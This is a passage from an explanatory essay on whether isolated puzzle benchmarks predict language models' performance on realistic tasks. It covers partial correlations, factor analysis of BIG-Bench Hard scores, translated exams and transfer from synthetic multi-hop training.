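Mook's defence covers the first two claims but not the third. It also covers failures less well than successes. In Chow's account, a theory implies an observation, and the theory is false if the observation doesn't appear. But the prediction that "a model that can follow an algorithm will solve Hanoi with ten disks" also assumes that the model won't make a mistake in 1,023 moves. If the model fails, it may be unable to follow the algorithm, or it may be able to follow it but have made a mistake along the way.

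### Why most benchmarks correlate

To support a forecast, researchers usually test many models on two benchmarks and calculate the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores fall on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

High correlations are common because larger and better-trained models do better at almost everything. A test of search could correlate with a test of software repair even if repairing software required no search. To check for this, researchers can calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores are related among models of equal general strength:

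partial correlation = (*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)).

Here *a* is the correlation between the two tests, and *b* and *c* are their correlations with general strength. Suppose an isolated test and a realistic test correlate at 0.80 with each other, and at 0.90 and 0.85 with general strength. General strength alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 between them, so the numerator is only 0.035. The denominator is √(0.19 × 0.2775), or about 0.23, which gives a partial correlation of about 0.15.

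In this example, scores on the isolated test still predict scores on the realistic one well, but so would scores on almost any broad benchmark. The isolated test adds very little information beyond what a broad benchmark provides, so it is weak evidence that the two tests share a specific ability.

Estimating a partial correlation precisely takes many models. With 30 models, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 0.15 runs from about −0.23 to 0.49. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.15 would take about 350 models, while 30 would usually be enough to detect one of 0.50.

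The result also depends on how researchers measure general strength. Suppose they use model size, and it has a correlation of only 0.60 with each test. The partial correlation is then about 0.69, because size misses most of what makes models strong. Using an average over many puzzles could instead adjust for too much. If most of the puzzles require search, the adjustment would remove part of the ability the researchers want to study.

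Isolated scores also correlate more strongly with performance on real tasks across the full range of models, from tiny to leading, than among the few a buyer would consider. If the buyer's candidates have isolated-test scores that are half as spread out, a correlation of 0.80 falls to about 0.55, assuming the relationship is otherwise the same.

Exam scores and scores on patient cases were almost uncorrelated (about −0.06) across the seven models that Alaa and colleagues tested, although seven models are too few to establish the true correlation.

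### Predicting one score from others

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzes the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of short reasoning and language puzzles. The correlation between two tasks averaged 0.64. It was 0.93 for two tasks about reading attributes from lists, but 0.11 for a task about sports and one about who is lying. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average fell to 0.48.

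The remaining correlation could still come from general strength rather than specific abilities, because model size is an incomplete measure of general strength. Models of the same size differ in training data and methods.

Earlier researchers had used factor analysis, which explains many scores by a few underlying abilities, called factors. Ilić and Gignac, whose work Kearns reviews, tried to fit categories from human psychology, such as fluid reasoning, to the scores of 591 models. The categories didn't fit, and one general factor explained about 66% of the variation.

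Kearns argues that such a general factor largely reflects model size. In a standard analysis of the BIG-Bench Hard scores, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the factors captured. In Kearns's own model, which includes size explicitly and uses a curved relationship between ability and score, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%.

The curve probably caused most of the split in the general factor, because a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split, at 41% and 37%. That comparison therefore doesn't show that adding size broke up the factor.

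Kearns then tested how well the factors predict scores on a new task. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns used the weaker 80% of models to learn how those abilities relate to scores on the omitted task, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The table shows the average error on rescaled scores.

| Predictor | Average error (lower is better) |
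|---|---|
| Kearns's factors | 1.16 |
| Principal components, an existing method | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

Scores on similar tasks predict a new score much better than size does. Kearns's method beat the existing one on 12 of 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and one task accounts for about 70% of the gap in the averages. Kearns acknowledges that all the tasks come from the same collection of contrived puzzles, so the results don't show how well puzzles predict real work.

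The general scales of Zhou and colleagues, which rate what each question demands, could help predict performance on real tasks because they apply to any kind of question. Researchers can rate a new task's demands and then check a model's record on questions with similar demands. More detailed profiles may not improve predictions much, though. In the planning study by Huang and colleagues, predictions improved only modestly when they accounted for two skills instead of one.

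Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, directly tested whether one benchmark adds information about another. They studied knowledge tests, but the method would work equally well for reasoning tests. Developers often translate MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam, to test models in other languages. Thellmann and colleagues compared these translations with tests originally written in five Nordic and Baltic languages, using 29 models and seven pairs of tests.

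Adding the translated exam score to predictions that already used model size and language proficiency improved them robustly for four pairs, marginally for two and not at all for one. It was most useful for predicting scores on Swedish university entrance and professional exams, where it explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models (95% confidence interval 3.8% to 25.3%). It did not significantly improve predictions for a test of facts about Sweden.

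The translated exam was therefore more useful when its content overlapped with the other test. But the test of Swedish facts was also the only one without answer options, so its format may explain part of the difference.

### Training on synthetic tasks and testing on real questions

Researchers can also train a model on an isolated task and test whether it improves on a realistic one. This avoids the problem that strong models do well on everything, because it compares the same model before and after training.

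*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that require combining several facts. One of its generators writes short biographies of invented people and asks questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" The others produce arithmetic word problems, family-tree questions, and Knights and Knaves puzzles.

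The researchers used reinforcement learning to train four small models, with up to about 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 questions from each generator in turn. They then tested the models on five sets of multi-step questions, most of them based on Wikipedia. After training on the invented biographies, the smallest model's scores rose by 56% to 131% relative to their starting values. Training on the other three generators also helped.

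The invented worlds contain no facts about the real one, so the models can't have improved by learning the answers. They must have gained something that both kinds of question use, which Kabra and colleagues call knowledge composition, the skill of chaining facts together. In support of this, the models also scored higher on questions with more steps than any they had trained on, and their written reasoning contained more of the correct intermediate answers.

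But the shared factor could be something else, such as learning the answer format. Kabra and colleagues tested this by rewarding models only for putting their answer between the required markers. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each combine two Wikipedia paragraphs, from 0.02 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of that model's gain from the synthetic questions may therefore have come from learning the format.

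The researchers conclude that format training didn't help their other models. Yet Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 to 0.64 with format training alone, and reached only 0.67 after training on the arithmetic problems. The first increase could be noise, or format training could account for most of the total gain.

Training might also teach a model to read the whole prompt or to keep working until it reaches an answer. These habits would help with almost any question, which would explain why even training on arithmetic problems improved answers to Wikipedia questions. Training on one-step questions from the same generators would be a useful control. If scores rose just as much, the gains would not come from learning to chain facts.

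The kind of training also mattered. Kabra and colleagues compared models trained to imitate worked solutions to the arithmetic problems with models trained through reinforcement learning to reach correct answers.

| Model | Training | Arithmetic problems | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Imitating solutions | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reinforcement learning | 0.65 | 0.48 |
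| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Imitating solutions | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reinforcement learning | 0.85 | 0.67 |

For the smaller model, imitation gave the higher score on the synthetic problems but the lower score on the Wikipedia questions. Successful transfer therefore doesn't guarantee that synthetic scores will predict which version does better on real questions, even when both versions start out as the same model.

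HotpotQA is only partly realistic. The prompt includes every paragraph the model needs, along with some irrelevant ones, so the model doesn't have to find its own sources. Training on real questions of the same kind still worked better than training on synthetic ones.

### Designs that connect isolated and realistic tests

Designers can combine the strengths of both kinds of test by presenting one problem at several levels of realism. The scheduling puzzle about tutors could appear first as a bare list of constraints, then as a story, then as a set of emails, with the same timetable and answer each time. The table shows invented scores for two models.

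| Version | What it adds | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of constraints | Search only, as far as possible | 95% | 60% |
| Story | Reading | 92% | 58% |
| Story spread over unrelated emails | Finding what matters | 60% | 57% |
| Emails that omit one constraint | Noticing the gap and asking | 55% | 55% |

The models do equally well on the most realistic version, but they have different weaknesses. Model A searches well but has trouble following the emails, while Model B reads the emails well but often fails to find the timetable. Model A would seem much better at the job if we tested only with the constraint list, and testing only with the most realistic version would not show what either model needs to improve.

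Some existing question sets could form part of such a series. For CounterfactualQA, one of the five sets Kabra and colleagues used, researchers took questions from HotpotQA and two similar sets and rewrote them by hand to remove facts a model might remember. Comparing a model's scores on the original and rewritten questions would help to separate memory from reasoning. But Kabra and colleagues drew a random sample from each set, so their scores aren't for matched pairs of questions.

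Designers can also measure confounds separately, as Thellmann and colleagues did for language proficiency. The format training by Kabra and colleagues served a similar purpose. If such side tests explain most of the differences between models, the main score is weak evidence about the target ability.

Finally, researchers can give the same models an isolated test and a realistic one, and report whether the isolated score helps predict the realistic one after accounting for general strength. A good forecast should also include cases where there will be no difference, as the one about Welsh digits did. For example, a search test should predict performance on timetabling better than performance on summarising documents.

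A recent puzzle benchmark shows why isolated scores need to be compared with performance on real tasks. *Query Your Way Out* (Cheng, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify 960 specialised concepts, such as rare diseases, by asking up to 15 multiple-choice questions about each. Another language model answered the questions by consulting the concept's Wikipedia article. GPT-5 did best, identifying 33.4% of the concepts.

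Cheng and colleagues report that most open reasoning models did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, identified 7.2% of the concepts, compared with 16.4% for DeepSeek V3. Qwen3-235B scored 6.6% with reasoning and 12.6% without. The open reasoning models tended to settle on a candidate early and then ask questions that could only confirm it. The researchers conclude that these models struggle to use step-by-step reasoning to reach specialised knowledge.

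The evidence for a general gap between reasoning and knowledge is thin. The results include only two open pairs of a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart, because the third open reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, has none there. Two reasoning models, GPT-5 and o3, came first and fourth. The two models in a pair can also differ in more than reasoning, since developers train them differently.

The task also combines at least two abilities, knowing obscure concepts and asking questions that narrow them down. In principle, 15 questions are enough, since 12 well-chosen questions could separate all 6.4 million Wikipedia titles that the researchers started from if each question had four options and the feedback always identified the right one. A low score could come from poor questions or from not knowing the concept.

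Two extra versions of the test would help separate these causes. One would give the model a list of candidate concepts with short descriptions, so that it would need much less knowledge. The other would give it a full description and ask it to name the concept, which would test knowledge without a search. Cheng and colleagues compare their task to a doctor questioning a patient, and that comparison could be tested with a set of real diagnostic interviews.
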